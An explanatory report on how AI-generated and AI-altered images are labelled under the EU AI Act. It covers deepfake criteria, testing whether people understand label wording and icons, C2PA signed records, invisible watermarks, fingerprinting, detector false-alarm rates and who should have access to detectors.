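The fourth criterion decides most of the difficult cases. The deployer's intention is irrelevant, so an innocent illustration can be a deepfake. The setting matters, because audiences do not expect the scenery in a feature film to be real. The European Commission says that AI backgrounds behind real actors are unlikely to count as deepfakes, but that making an actor look younger probably does. If the audience is likely to include children, older people or others who may be easier to deceive, deployers have to consider them too. Erasing a passer-by from the background may be too trivial to matter, but substantial changes to the background of a news photograph could matter.

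These criteria require judgement, and even experts apply them differently. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) turned them into written instructions for sorting social media posts. Three annotators with considerable experience of AI content refined the instructions over several rounds. When pairs of them judged 450 posts independently, they agreed on between 79% and 98% of posts, depending on the question. After correcting for chance, agreement was moderate to substantial. A platform should expect at least as much disagreement among its own staff, and should let people appeal.

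The fourth criterion also helps with the label's wording. Anyone who decides that people would wrongly take a picture for authentic has already decided that it could mislead them. The AI Act requires only a disclosure that someone used AI to generate or manipulate the content, but a platform that has made this judgement knows enough to add "could mislead people". A label combining the two lowered belief most in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues. A platform would still need a fact-checker to say that the event never happened.

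### A colour correction, a face swap and a furnished room

A news photographer takes a dim picture of a flooded street, then uses an AI tool to brighten it and remove a blue cast. This is standard editing, and the result is still a real photograph of the flood. It needs neither a machine-readable mark nor a deepfake label, and a "Made with AI" label would be false. If the newspaper signs its pictures, the signed record can list the edits for anyone who wants to check.

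The European Commission treats extreme changes to colour and contrast as substantial when they alter a picture's meaning. Darkening the sky and water in a photo until a shallow flood looks deadly would qualify. A platform that finds only a mark for AI editing cannot distinguish this edit from one that leaves the meaning intact. It would need the original picture or a description of the edit. Without either, its label should say no more than "Edited with an AI tool".

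In the second picture, someone has used AI to put a minister's face on a man leaving a casino. Face replacement requires a mark, and the picture also meets all four deepfake criteria because it closely resembles a real person in a plausible event and viewers would take it for a genuine photograph. "AI-generated" would be a poor label because the casino, the street and the man's body are real, and someone defending the fake could point to them as proof that the label is wrong.

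"The face in this picture was replaced using AI" is more accurate and more useful. A labeller can support it with the editing record or a forensic examination, without knowing where the minister was that night. "The minister was not there" is a stronger claim that may be impossible to establish quickly. The label also should not depend entirely on the tool. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs large platforms, covers manipulated content whatever the technique. A face swap made by hand in Photoshop deceives people just as well, so a platform could use "altered" when it is unsure whether AI was used.

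A documentary may give a witness an AI-generated face to protect her from reprisals. The film still needs a disclosure, but the label can include the reason: "Face changed with AI to protect the speaker." LeeYouk cites research in which people responded better to AI-generated news images when the stated reason was privacy than when they saw a simple disclaimer or the stated reason was saving money. The labeller has to be confident that the reason is true, since a forger could write the same sentence.

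The third picture is an estate agent's photograph of an empty flat, to which an AI tool has added a sofa, a rug and a dining table. The tool has generated new objects and changed what the picture shows, so its output probably needs a machine-readable mark. Whether the picture is a deepfake is harder to decide. It meets the first three criteria, because it shows a real flat with furniture that could plausibly exist.

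The fourth depends on what buyers would believe. In one of the European Commission's examples, a real car in front of an AI-generated background is not a deepfake as long as the advertisement does not mislead people about the car. The agent could argue that the flat is likewise the product and the sofa is only background. But the Commission also counts AI-generated product images as deepfakes if they mislead people by making the product look better than it is. Undersized furniture can make a room look larger, and some buyers may think the furniture comes with the flat.

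The agent should therefore label the picture, and this is the easiest of the three cases because she knows exactly what changed. "Furniture added with AI; the flat is sold empty" answers the buyer's likely questions, and the original photograph next to it lets the buyer judge the size of the room. If the tool also removed a damp patch or widened a window, she should use only the original, because a buyer could read "furniture added with AI" and still not know that the wall was damp.

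## Choosing words and symbols that people understand

The estate agent's label has nine words. Most labels have to be shorter, and some are only a small icon, so designers have to check whether people understand them as intended. Makers of safety signs have had this problem for decades and have a standard test for it.

To test a symbol, a tester shows it to people who haven't been taught its meaning, explains where they would see it, and asks them to write down what they think it means. Judges then sort the answers into correct ones, wrong ones, and ones that are roughly the opposite of the intended meaning, a mistake known as critical confusion. A well-known case is the crossed-out figure of a pregnant woman on packs of isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects. Some women thought it meant that the drug would prevent pregnancy, which put them in more danger than if the symbol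 had meant nothing to them.

Researchers usually cite two pass marks for safety symbols. The American standard, ANSI Z535.3, requires at least 85% correct answers and no more than 5% critical confusion. They quote 67% correct for its international counterpart, ISO 3864. Both standards cover physical hazards, and the EU's code of practice sets no pass mark for AI labels, so a designer who applies these figures to AI labels is using them outside their intended purpose. The stricter American limits are the better choice for recipients, who get no training and have only a few seconds.

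### Scoring an AI icon

Suppose a platform designs a round badge to show that someone used AI to make or alter a picture. The badge has the letters "AI" and a small flourish that looks a little like a tick. The platform shows 100 people a news picture with the badge in the corner and asks them what the badge means. The answers here are invented.

| Typical answer | Score | People |
|---|---|---|
| "A computer made this picture" or "They changed it with AI" | Correct | 74 |
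| "This has been checked and is true" | Critical confusion | 9 |
| "Tap here to ask AI about the picture" | Wrong | 10 |
| "No idea" | Don't know | 7 |

The badge scored 74%, but another 100 people would have given a slightly different result. A common way to estimate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of people and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

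(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 74 correct answers out of 100, this gives a range of about 65% to 82%. The badge fails the American test because even the top of the range is below 85%. It seems to pass the 67% mark, but the true share could be slightly below it.

The nine people who thought someone had checked the picture are a bigger problem. They took the badge as a reason to believe a picture it was meant to make them question, so they would have been better off without the badge. The interval for critical confusion runs from about 5% to 16%, and the limit is 5%, so the flourish has to be removed.

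A better result could still be inconclusive. If only three people in 100 had made this mistake, the interval would run from 1% to 8%. At the same 3% rate, the platform would need to test about 500 people for the whole interval to fall below 5%. A test on 100 people is useful for catching a bad icon early, but it is too small to show that a design is safe.

The judges should write their scoring rules before they see any answers, because some answers will be hard to score. "It's fake" is a fair reading of a label on Ian Weber's picture of Maduro, but it would be wrong for a real photograph with a replaced background, and could lead someone to dismiss a real event. The test should include both true and false posts. A survey described by CISPA, a German cybersecurity research centre, did this by pairing real and AI-generated images with true and false text. With all four combinations, a researcher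 can see whether people treat a label about the picture as a judgment of whether the story is true.

### How the browser padlock failed

The padlock in web browsers has been in use much longer than any AI icon. Browsers have displayed it since the 1990s to indicate an encrypted connection to a website, which stops outsiders from reading or changing the traffic. Encryption is not evidence that the website's owner is honest, because a criminal's copy of a bank's login page can have an encrypted connection too.

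Google tried to make Chrome's security symbols clearer. For *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators* (2016), Felt and colleagues surveyed 1,329 people about the symbols, then tested 40 icons and seven short phrases on thousands of others. Chrome adopted the new designs, including a redrawn padlock, but when Google tested people's understanding again in 2021, only 11% of participants knew precisely what the padlock meant.

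When Google announced in 2023 that Chrome would drop the padlock, it pointed out that nearly all phishing sites used encryption and so displayed the padlock too. That September, Chrome replaced it with a pair of sliders, like the settings icon in many apps. Google reasoned that sliders do not suggest a site is trustworthy and look more clickable. Chrome continued to mark unencrypted sites as "Not secure".

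Browsers had also tried a more informative signal. They displayed a business's name beside the web address, often in green, if the site had an extended-validation (EV) certificate, which a certificate company issues after checking that the business legally exists. Jackson and colleagues tested this in 2007 by asking 27 people to judge whether websites were real or fake. Participants without training did not notice the indicator and did no better than those whose browser lacked it. Those who read a help file about the browser's security features became more likely to accept both real and fake sites as real.

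That study was very small, but *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson et al., 2019) describes a much larger field experiment that Google ran later. Google removed the EV indicator for some Chrome users and compared their behaviour with that of users who kept it. If people had been relying on the name, more of them should have hesitated or left when it disappeared. Most measures of behaviour did not change, and in September 2019 Chrome moved the name into a panel that users have to open.

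The name could also mislead the few people who did read it. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll legally registered "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and obtained an EV certificate for it. The certificate accurately named his company, which was a different business from the well-known payments company Stripe.

### From the padlock to the "CR" pin

The Content Credentials pin, which has the letters "CR", could fail in much the same way. A hurried viewer may think that someone has vouched for the scene, and forgers can obtain the pin too. A designer who tests the pin should therefore count the answer "this picture is real" as critical confusion, even when the picture happens to be real.

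Carroll's experiment suggests that readers may misunderstand the summary behind the pin, too. "Signed by the Daily Courier" helps only readers who know the newspaper and would notice that the name "Daily Courier Online" belongs to someone else. Researchers can easily miss this problem if they test only famous publishers' names.

The comparison is also limited because encryption protects people who have never noticed the padlock, while a signed record helps recipients only if they read it or a platform acts on it. Google could therefore make the padlock less prominent without making anyone's connection less secure, but hiding the pin would remove the only sign that a record exists.

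Platforms also cannot copy Chrome's approach of warning people about unencrypted websites. That worked because encryption had become normal. Most photographs still have no Content Credentials, so putting a "Not verified" warning on every photograph without them would discredit many authentic ones.

A neutral symbol like Chrome's sliders would avoid false reassurance, but people would have to open it to learn anything. The better solution for recipients is to put the important fact beside the pin in words, such as "AI-generated", and show the rest of the record when they open the pin.

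### Words for AI and words for deception

In *What Label Should Be Applied to Content Produced by Generative AI?*, Epstein and colleagues (2023) examined which terms people associate with AI-made content and which with misleading content. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) summarises the study as finding that people most consistently linked "AI-generated" with content made using AI. The term was a poor way to identify misleading content, for which "Manipulated" and "Not Real" were better.

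This fits the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, in which "Manipulated" lowered belief in misleading posts more than "AI-Generated" did. No single term conveyed both messages well in the study by Epstein and colleagues, which is another reason to put both on the label.

Gamage and colleagues then tested ten complete label designs on 911 people recruited online in August 2024. Each participant saw eight social media images. A control group saw them without labels, while everyone else saw one design on all eight. Some designs had a red warning sign and the words "Deepfake content", others had a plain "Made with AI", and one had the Content Credentials symbol with a description of the image's history. Four of the images were made or edited with AI and four were real, so half of the labels were wrong.

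All ten designs made people more inclined to think that the images came from AI. "Made with AI" in plain text at the bottom of the image scored highest, averaging 3.50 on a five-point scale. The same words with a cluster of diamond shapes, which many apps use for their AI features, scored 3.46. But the differences between designs were small, and the choice of label accounted for only about 0.6% of the variation in people's answers.

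The diamonds therefore added nothing measurable to the words. On their own they would probably do worse, because people who have seen them on buttons for AI tools could easily mistake them for another button. Smashing Magazine's *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (2026) advises designers to pair any icon with plain text such as "AI-generated".

The Content Credentials design drew the most trust, averaging 3.44 out of 5, but it was among the designs that conveyed the use of AI poorly. Some participants liked its detail, but others complained that it had too much to read, and one wrote that "CR wasn't clear what it meant". People may have trusted it because it looked official and thorough, which is worrying because they did not fully understand it.

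The trust result is also weaker than it looks. Only 62 people rated the Content Credentials design, compared with 81 to 98 for each of the others. The next-highest design scored 3.35, and with groups this small the difference could easily be chance. Gamage and colleagues excluded participants who answered a question about the label's content incorrectly, so the Content Credentials group may be smaller because more people failed to take that label in. If so, its score comes from the people who understood it best. Because every design was wrong on half of the images, more trust was also not necessarily better.

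It is less clear which design people trusted least. The paper's discussion of participants' comments identifies the red "Deepfake content" warning as the least trusted, but in its table of averages that design scores 3.20 and another scores lower, at 3.00.

In their comments, some participants were unsure whether "deepfake" meant that AI had made the image or that a person had edited it by hand, and one called the word "almost an outdated term". It is a poor choice for a label, although lawyers need it because the AI Act defines it. Several people asked for "AI-generated" instead and wanted to know what had changed.

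"Made with AI" scored high but is also ambiguous, because it fits both generated and retouched pictures. Gamage and colleagues asked whether people believed that AI had created *or* significantly altered each image, so their experiment could not detect whether people confused the two. "AI-generated image" and "Photo edited with AI" are almost as short and distinguish between them.

### Letter grades and longer labels

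Forstner, Lysova and colleagues at the University of Bergen tried a different solution, a letter grade. In *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System*, they designed an "Image Trust Score" that summarised the quality of the information about a picture's origin. It resembles the Nutri-Score, the A-to-E grade on food packaging in several European countries. They tested coloured and black-and-white versions against a simplified C2PA label and no label, with 202 people in Britain and the US.

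Participants chose articles to read from a mock news site over three rounds. They then rated the labels on a seven-point scale and picked from a list what they thought the labels meant. They found the grades easier to understand than the C2PA label, with a median rating for immediate understanding of about 5 for the coloured grade, 4.5 for the black-and-white one and 4 for the C2PA label. They also considered both grades more useful for choosing articles.

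Their answers about the meaning were much less encouraging. Across the three labels, 44% of participants thought the label rated how trustworthy the article was, although it referred only to the picture. If this counted as critical confusion, it would be almost nine times the American limit for safety signs. The figures are not directly comparable, because the list of possible answers probably prompted some people to choose a meaning they would not have thought of themselves. But the error is serious, because a false story can have a well-documented photograph.

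Forstner and colleagues also scored answers generously. They accepted "how trustworthy the image is" as correct. A stricter judge would not, because a photograph with a complete record can still show a staged scene, or its signer may have lied. Even an AI-generated picture could earn an "A" on a scale that measures the quality of the record.

The experiment used only the "A" grade, to avoid differences in how people interpreted the other letters, so it did not test whether people would take a "D" as evidence of forgery when the only reason for the grade was an old camera. Nutri-Score can combine sugar, salt and fat into one grade because they all affect health. But where a picture came from and whether a story is true are separate questions, and a single letter may lead people to confuse them.

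An explanation behind the label did little to correct these mistakes, because hardly anyone opened it. Only 2% of people shown the coloured grade clicked for more information, compared with 4% of those shown the C2PA label and 6% of those shown the black-and-white grade. The most important information therefore has to be on the label itself.

Another question is how much text a label can hold. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asked 105 participants, nearly all undergraduates, to rate labels of three lengths. The shortest said "AI-generated". The medium one added a description of the image and the name of the AI model. The longest also warned that the image might not accurately represent real events.

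Participants rated the longest label clearest, about 0.7 points above the shortest on a five-point scale. The published differences imply that the warning added about 0.6 points, while the description and model name together added only about 0.1. The model's name did make the label seem more informative, and 40% of participants stressed such technical details in a separate question. But if there is room for only one more line, it should plainly state what the AI label means for the viewer.

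Chen and colleagues had students rate how clear the labels were but did not check whether they understood them correctly. This matters because the Bergen study found that people who saw the C2PA label often overestimated how well they understood it. The students also had to look at each label, whereas people on a phone may scroll past it. More detail in the labels made no difference to how believable the students found the images.

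There is also some evidence against long labels. PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026) cites a practitioner's guide, which cites research finding that readers trusted brief disclosures more than long ones that listed specific tools and described how staff had supervised them. This is weak, third-hand evidence, and it concerns trust more than understanding. Still, a list of tools is of little use to most recipients, who would learn more from "The crowd in this photo was added with AI".

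### The EU's three icons

The EU has chosen to combine letters and words. The code of practice by Bontcheva and colleagues, published on 10 June 2026, includes an optional icon in three variants. The European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* explains when to use each one.

| Icon | When to use it | Example from the Commission | What the icon leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
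| "AI" | AI was involved, or the publisher adds its own text or a further layer of information | A video with the text "voices generated with", followed by the icon | What the AI did, unless the publisher adds it |
| "AI GENERATED" | AI produced everything, and people contributed only the prompt | A video of a politician or an invented event | Whether any such event took place |
| "AI MODIFIED" | AI changed part of something that a person had made | A politician's face swapped into a real photograph | Which part changed, and how much it matters |

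The Commission's other example of modified content is a picture of an empty flat to which someone has added furniture using AI. This suggests that the Commission regards at least some such pictures as deepfakes, which strengthens the case for the estate agent's label. But the label would use the same two words as the one on the picture of the minister's swapped face. The agent and the newspaper should both also say what was changed, which the code encourages but does not require.

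Signatories to the code only have to display the letters "AI", but the Commission's own user test suggests that adding a text label would work better. Its icon page reports that performance improved "across all measures" when a label such as "modified" accompanied the basic icon. The annex to the code is slightly more cautious. Researchers ran tests in several member states, measuring perceived authenticity, noticeability and recognition, understanding, and trust. All the designs were noticed well, but the ones with a clear text label did significantly better on noticeability and clarity.

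The figures behind these statements appear to be unpublished as of early December 2026. The annex said the findings and methodology would become public, but neither the annex nor the icon page gives the number of participants, the countries, the questions or the scores, so we cannot tell whether any of the icons would pass the safety-sign tests. If the text had raised correct answers from 40% to 60%, for example, the improvement would be large but the icon would still fail both pass marks. The Commission also has not reported how many people, if any, thought "AI" meant that an AI system had checked the content.

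Researchers at AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, advised the group drafting the code that user testing before deployment was essential. The Commission did test the AI icons, but a publisher choosing between them has only the Commission's summary to consult. The Commission has published this kind of research before. In December 2025 it released the final report on a label for guarantees of durability on consumer products. That report, London Economics' *Design and behavioural research study to create an EU harmonised label* (2025), describes an experiment on whether people could understand and recognise the designs. A comparable report on the AI icons would let others check the result.

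Choosing between "generated" and "modified" may also be harder than the icons make it look. The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) reports that the drafters had removed an earlier classification separating AI-generated from AI-assisted content. The final icons bring back a simpler version of it. In *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, an analysis of the March draft, Sekwenz (2026) argues that the categories leave important thresholds unresolved, such as when a beauty filter, an extended background or an automatic caption counts as a modification.

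Some cases at the other end of the scale are also difficult. Suppose an illustrator generates a realistic street scene, then repaints several faces by hand. "AI GENERATED" does not strictly apply because AI did not produce everything, and "AI MODIFIED" does not apply because the original picture was not made by a human. The honest choice is the basic icon with a short explanation.

Publishers may have a financial reason to prefer "modified" to "generated". PPC Land reports that the law firm Bird & Bird argues "generated" may imply that a work has no human author, and copyright law does not protect such works. "Modified" is therefore safer for a company that wants to hold copyright in its pictures. PPC Land also says audiences understood "modified" better in the Commission's test, but the published summary compares icons with and without text, not one word with the other. Given the financial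 incentive, an auditor should check whether pictures a publisher labels "modified" began as human-made ones.

The icon's English letters could also confuse some people. The code requires "AI" unless a country's language laws rule it out, but the usual abbreviation is "IA" in French, Spanish and Italian, and "KI" in German. Many people will know "AI" anyway, but older people and children may not, and under the code, signatories should consider both groups. A publisher should test the icon in its audience's language and include people who rarely use AI.

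For audio, the code calls for a short spoken disclaimer in simple language. It also allows an "earcon", a brief sound with a fixed meaning, if the publisher teaches people what it means through a public campaign or repeated explanations. Spoken words are the better choice until people have learned that meaning, because listeners can't guess that two rising notes mean "AI made this voice" and the earcon would fail a comprehension test.

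CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* reports the Commission's advice to use plain language, avoid jargon and make labels readable by assistive technologies. People can still misunderstand a label that follows this advice, so publishers should run their own tests. For the minister's face swap, a publisher could show one group the label "AI MODIFIED" and another "AI MODIFIED: face replaced", then ask both an open question about what is real in the picture. If people in the first group answer that the minister was at the casino and AI only improved the lighting, the two-word label is not clear enough.

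## Making the signal survive copying, editing and removal

A platform can label an image "AI-generated" only if it can still tell that AI made the image. Ordinary copying destroys some signals, and people who want to deceive can remove or fake others. How well a signal holds up depends mostly on whether its information is attached to the file, embedded in the content or stored in a database.

### Making and checking a signed record

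C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the standard for signed records, uses a photograph as its example. When someone takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard, the camera does the following:

1. It writes a set of statements about the picture, called assertions. These can include the camera's details, the location and a thumbnail.
2. It computes a hash, a short string calculated from the picture's data, and adds it as another assertion. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash, so the record fits only one exact version of the picture.
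3. It lists the assertions in a summary, called the claim, and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have.
4. It adds a certificate that names the signer and contains the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature.
5. It embeds the whole record in the image file.

To check the picture, software first uses the public key to confirm that the signature fits the claim. It then checks the certificate's issuer against C2PA's trust list of approved issuers, so a forger cannot issue their own certificate and pass. Finally, it computes the picture's hash again and compares it with the one in the record. If they differ, the picture has changed since the camera signed it.

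An AI generator follows the same steps but states that AI created the picture. Editing software that supports the C2PA standard adds a new signed record and keeps the earlier one as an "ingredient", so a checker can follow the picture's history (C2PA, 2025). Other software leaves either a record that no longer matches the picture or no record at all.

Certificates expire, so a long-lasting record also needs a time-stamp from a trusted service to show that the certificate was valid when the time-stamp was issued. A photographer working offline can add the time-stamp later if the certificate has not expired.

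*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026), a study for the European Commission, criticises C2PA for accepting expired and revoked certificates. The time-stamp largely resolves the problem with expired certificates. Revoked ones are more serious, because an issuer may revoke a certificate after someone steals the key, and C2PA only recommends that the record include the certificate's status. A platform that bases public labels on these records should look up the status itself.

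Fritz also points out that a record often exceeds 10 kilobytes and is sometimes larger than the picture, which gives image hosts a reason to strip it. A newer scheme, the Secure Evidence Attribution Label (SEAL), uses much smaller signatures and publishes its keys through the internet's domain name system. The smaller size would remove one reason to strip metadata, but a screenshot would still lose the signature.

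### Embedding and detecting an invisible watermark

An invisible watermark system has an embedder, a secret key and a detector. Commercial systems such as SynthID use neural networks, but a simpler scheme with invented numbers shows how the parts work together.

The key generates a random pattern of +1 or −1 for each pixel. The embedder makes each +1 pixel one brightness level lighter and each −1 pixel one level darker, a change nobody will notice among 256 levels. The detector subtracts the picture's average brightness from each pixel's brightness, multiplies the difference by the pattern's value at that pixel, and averages the products to get a score. In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative products roughly cancel, so the score is close to 0. In a marked picture, the embedder's change adds 1 to each product, so the score is close to 1.

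Larger unmarked pictures tend to score closer to 0. If brightness typically varies by σ levels and the picture has N pixels, the scores of unmarked pictures scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of σ/√N. For σ = 50 and a million pixels, that is 0.05. A marked picture's score of 1 is therefore 20 standard deviations above the average for unmarked pictures, so the detector will hardly ever miss it.

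The company then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the detector reports a watermark. If it wants the detector to flag only 1 in 10,000 unmarked pictures by mistake, it has to set the threshold 3.7 standard deviations above zero, at about 0.19. If someone crops the picture to 100 by 100 pixels, the standard deviation rises to 0.5 and the threshold to about 1.9, but the marked picture's score still averages 1. The detector would find the watermark in only about 4% of such crops.

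If the company accepted false alarms on 1 in 100 unmarked pictures, the detector would find 37% of the marked crops, but it would wrongly flag a hundred times as many unmarked pictures as before. The company could instead double the strength of the pattern. That would raise detection to about 61% at the original false alarm rate, though the pattern might become visible in a clear sky. All of these figures assume that the crop's position in the full picture is known. A real detector has to find that position, so resizing and rotation can also interfere with detection.

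In this scheme the false-alarm rate comes from the randomness of the key, so it is the same for every kind of picture. Fritz considers this important because no type of content then gets more than its share of false alarms. An AI detector's error rate, by contrast, may differ between wedding photographs, paintings and night-time footage.

To test how well a watermark survives, Fritz suggests measuring errors again after JPEG compression, blurring, resizing and cropping to the central 80% of the picture. Designers should also test screenshots and photographs of screens. EBU Spotlight (2026), the European Broadcasting Union's fact-checking site, found that Google's detector failed on a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. It also reports that when Reuters tested Meta's new detector in July, the tool missed some of Meta's own AI images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool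 was a preview and that heavy cropping could lose the signal.

A watermark that survives small edits also survives small edits that change the picture's meaning, so detecting it cannot show that the picture is unchanged since it was generated. The hash in a signed record can show this, because any change to the picture breaks the match.

### Finding a record after the file has lost it

C2PA's method for recovering lost metadata combines signed metadata, watermarking and fingerprinting. The company that makes the picture keeps a copy of the signed record in an online repository. It also puts an identifier in the picture's watermark or stores the picture's fingerprint with the record. When someone checks a copy that has no metadata, the software reads the identifier from the watermark and requests the matching record. If it finds no watermark, it can compute the copy's fingerprint and search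 for a match. C2PA calls a record that software can recover this way a Durable Content Credential.

One simple way to fingerprint a picture is to shrink it to an 8 by 8 grid of grey squares, then write 1 for every square brighter than average and 0 for every darker one, which gives 64 digits. A recompressed copy might differ from the original in two or three digits, while an unrelated picture would differ in about half. A service that accepts up to five differences would find most plain copies. But swapping one face in a crowd might leave all 64 digits unchanged, and two different pictures of a white boat on a dark sea might match. C2PA therefore recommends that users review fingerprint matches themselves.

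Even a recovered record will often fail the standard that Young and colleagues set for results shown to the public, which requires the file to match the hash exactly. Platforms routinely resize or recompress uploads, which changes the data even when nobody can see a difference. The second route to high confidence, through a watermark, therefore works mainly when someone has removed the metadata and left the rest of the file alone. For most copies on social media, a checker should show the recovered thumbnail beside the copy and say "This appears to be a version of a picture made with AI", so people can compare them.

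That would have helped with the Maduro picture. If its watermark had included an identifier and Google had stored the record, a fact-checker with a reasonably clean copy could have retrieved a thumbnail of the uncropped image, with the sparkle still in the corner, instead of searching the internet for a better version.

Fritz warns that when someone looks up a picture's record, the server's owner may see who is checking which picture. This could expose a reporter with leaked material. C2PA's design allows software to extract the identifier on the user's device and send only that. This keeps the picture private, but the server still receives a request about it.

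### Comparing the five signals

The table gives typical results. A particular product may do better or worse.

| Signal | Who can read it | Screenshot | Recompression | Deliberate removal | False attachment to real media |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible watermark | Anyone who recognises it | Survives if it is in the frame | Survives | Easy | Easy, because anyone can paste on a logo |
| Platform label | Anyone who sees the post there | Lost, unless the screenshot includes it | Unaffected on the platform, lost if someone reposts the file elsewhere | Easy, by reposting | Possible through a platform's error, a false declaration or a forged mark |
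| Signed metadata | Anyone with C2PA software | Lost | Usually lost or no longer matches | Very easy | Hard to forge another signer's signature, but a signer can make false statements |
| Invisible watermark | Anyone with access to the right detector | Often survives | Usually survives | Harder, but possible for a skilled person | Difficult to copy, but an AI editing tool may add a genuine one to a real photograph |
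| Fingerprint | Whoever can search the database | Often still matches | Usually still matches | Nothing to remove, but edits can prevent a match | Possible through a chance match or a false database entry |

No signal in the table is both readable by everyone and hard to remove. The visible watermark comes closest to serving someone who receives a forwarded screenshot, but it is also the easiest to fake. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms check whether a visible mark agrees with the file's signed record. This check would catch some pasted logos, but it can't help with a file that has no record.

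People can weaken an invisible watermark by making many small changes, keeping only part of the content, or having another AI model redraw it. Young and colleagues cite research in which removal succeeded almost every time with little loss of quality, and a study in which AI image editing broke watermarks built to withstand ordinary distortions. Someone who innocently asks a second AI tool to change a background may therefore erase the first tool's watermark, so the second tool should add its own. Young and colleagues expect signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints all to fail against governments and organised criminals.

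A file whose mark has been removed looks like the many files that never had one, so a careful viewer learns nothing from the missing mark. A false mark is often worse, because it gives people an apparent reason to reject a real photograph. A forger may be able to add one without breaking the watermark, as the trivially edited photograph described earlier shows. Young and colleagues propose a shared store of photographers' records as one defence. If a camera signed the original before the AI tool altered it, the earlier record could show that the original came first.

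Anyone can rewrite unsigned metadata, so a platform that displays dates or places from a file should either show only signed ones or clearly label unsigned ones as unverified.

### One false alarm in 10,000

Suppose a watermark detector wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 human-made files. If a platform uses it on a billion human-made uploads, it will put false AI labels on 100,000 of them:

1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100,000

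A fact-checker who uses the same detector on 200 human-made files a year can expect about one false alarm every 50 years. She will also compare the result with other evidence before publishing. The platform's users see the label immediately, so the uploader can object only after they have read it.

A small share of those mistakes could do great damage. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* describes a photograph of a charred body that circulated at the start of the Israel-Hamas war and that some observers dismissed as AI-generated. Several experts said it was probably real, but the doubts had already spread. An official-looking label on a picture like this would be even harder to undo.

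The proportion of labels that are wrong also depends on how common the watermark is. Let b be the share of uploads that have the watermark, t the share of those that the detector finds, and f its false-alarm rate. The share of wrong labels is then:

f(1 − b) / (f(1 − b) + tb)

If a detector wrongly labels 1 in 10,000 uploads that lack the watermark and correctly labels 90% of those that have it, about 1% of its labels are wrong when one upload in 100 has the watermark. When only one upload in 10,000 has it, about 53% are wrong. A detector for a little-used generator could therefore produce more false labels than true ones, even if it is as accurate as the detector for a popular one.

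Running several detectors increases false positives. Fritz notes that without a common watermark, a platform would need a different detector for each company's scheme. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 1 in 10,000 human-made files and their errors are independent, together they will flag about 1 in 1,000, or a million per billion human-made uploads.

A stricter threshold solves much of the problem for watermarks. In the simplified scheme above, allowing only one false alarm in 100 million would put the threshold 5.6 standard deviations above zero. An undamaged picture scores 20, so the detector would still find it easily. The platform would mainly miss small crops and badly damaged copies. It could use the strict threshold for automatic labels and leave weaker matches for people to review. This arithmetic covers only chance errors, and a forged watermark can pass any threshold. Forgery is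 the greater risk for an investigator who handles a few hundred files.

Companies also need to test enough files to support the false alarm rate they advertise. If a detector raises no false alarms on n independent human-made files, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate of 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 such files with no false alarms.

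The Decoder reports on a much smaller test by the research organisation Epoch AI, which tried three AI text detectors on 495 human-written passages. Even if a detector made no mistakes on those passages, its true error rate could still be about 0.6%, or 1 in 165. The real uncertainty is greater because the passages came from only 99 authors and, as Epoch AI acknowledges, were not fully independent. The test was better suited to showing how often detectors miss AI text. When models imitated a particular author's style, detectors missed up to one in five AI passages.

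Image detectors have a similar weakness. The New York Times found that the ones it tested were better at recognising real images than fakes, which is safer for public labels than the reverse, but most missed AI alterations to real photographs. When the White House posted an altered image of a woman arrested in Minneapolis, most of the detectors judged it real. AI detectors are therefore a poor replacement for a lost watermark when a small edit changes what a photograph shows.

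### Who should be able to use a detector?

A recipient who doubts a picture needs a detector that anyone can use, and so does a reporter at a small newspaper with no contacts at Google or Meta. Public access also lets outsiders test whether the detector works.

Access to the detector also helps people who want to remove the watermark. They can change a file slightly, run the detector again, and repeat until it no longer finds the watermark. Security researchers call this an oracle attack. Exact scores make the attack easier because they show whether each change helped.

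Fritz considers letting platforms, and perhaps police on request, detect the watermark but not the public. This protects the key but leaves recipients dependent on the platforms. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a company opens its watermark detector to the public. A company could let the public detector read one watermark and reserve another for investigators. Someone who used the public detector to remove the first watermark would then get no direct feedback on whether the second was still there.

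Companies can also strengthen AI detectors by training them on images designed to evade detection. In Microsoft's experiments, this cut the success rate of attacks from 41% to 2% when the attackers could not see inside the detector. The result suggests that companies can do more to protect detectors than keep them secret, but it may not carry over to new attacks or to watermark detectors.

For images, a free online checker that gives a simple answer and limits repeated use seems the best compromise. The company keeps the key on its own servers and can block someone who submits hundreds of slightly different versions of one file. The EU code also makes free access the default. According to DLA Piper, a company may provide detection as an online service, downloadable software or a public specification. Downloadable software gives users more privacy, but the company can't limit how often they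 use it.

The code lets companies restrict text-watermark detectors to verified experts because short passages give unreliable results. Suppose a secret key marks half the words as favoured, and the watermark nudges the AI model to use them 60% of the time. An unwatermarked 100-word passage would contain about 50 favoured words, but roughly 1 in 35 would contain 60 or more by chance. In an unwatermarked 1,000-word passage, the chance of 600 or more is less than one in a billion.

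Rewriting weakens the signal even in the longer text. If someone replaces half of the words without regard to the key, the expected number of favoured words falls from 600 to 550. About 1 in 1,000 ordinary texts would reach that number by chance. A teacher who pasted a student's paragraph into a detector might take such a match as proof of cheating, but an expert would ask how long the passage was and look for drafts.

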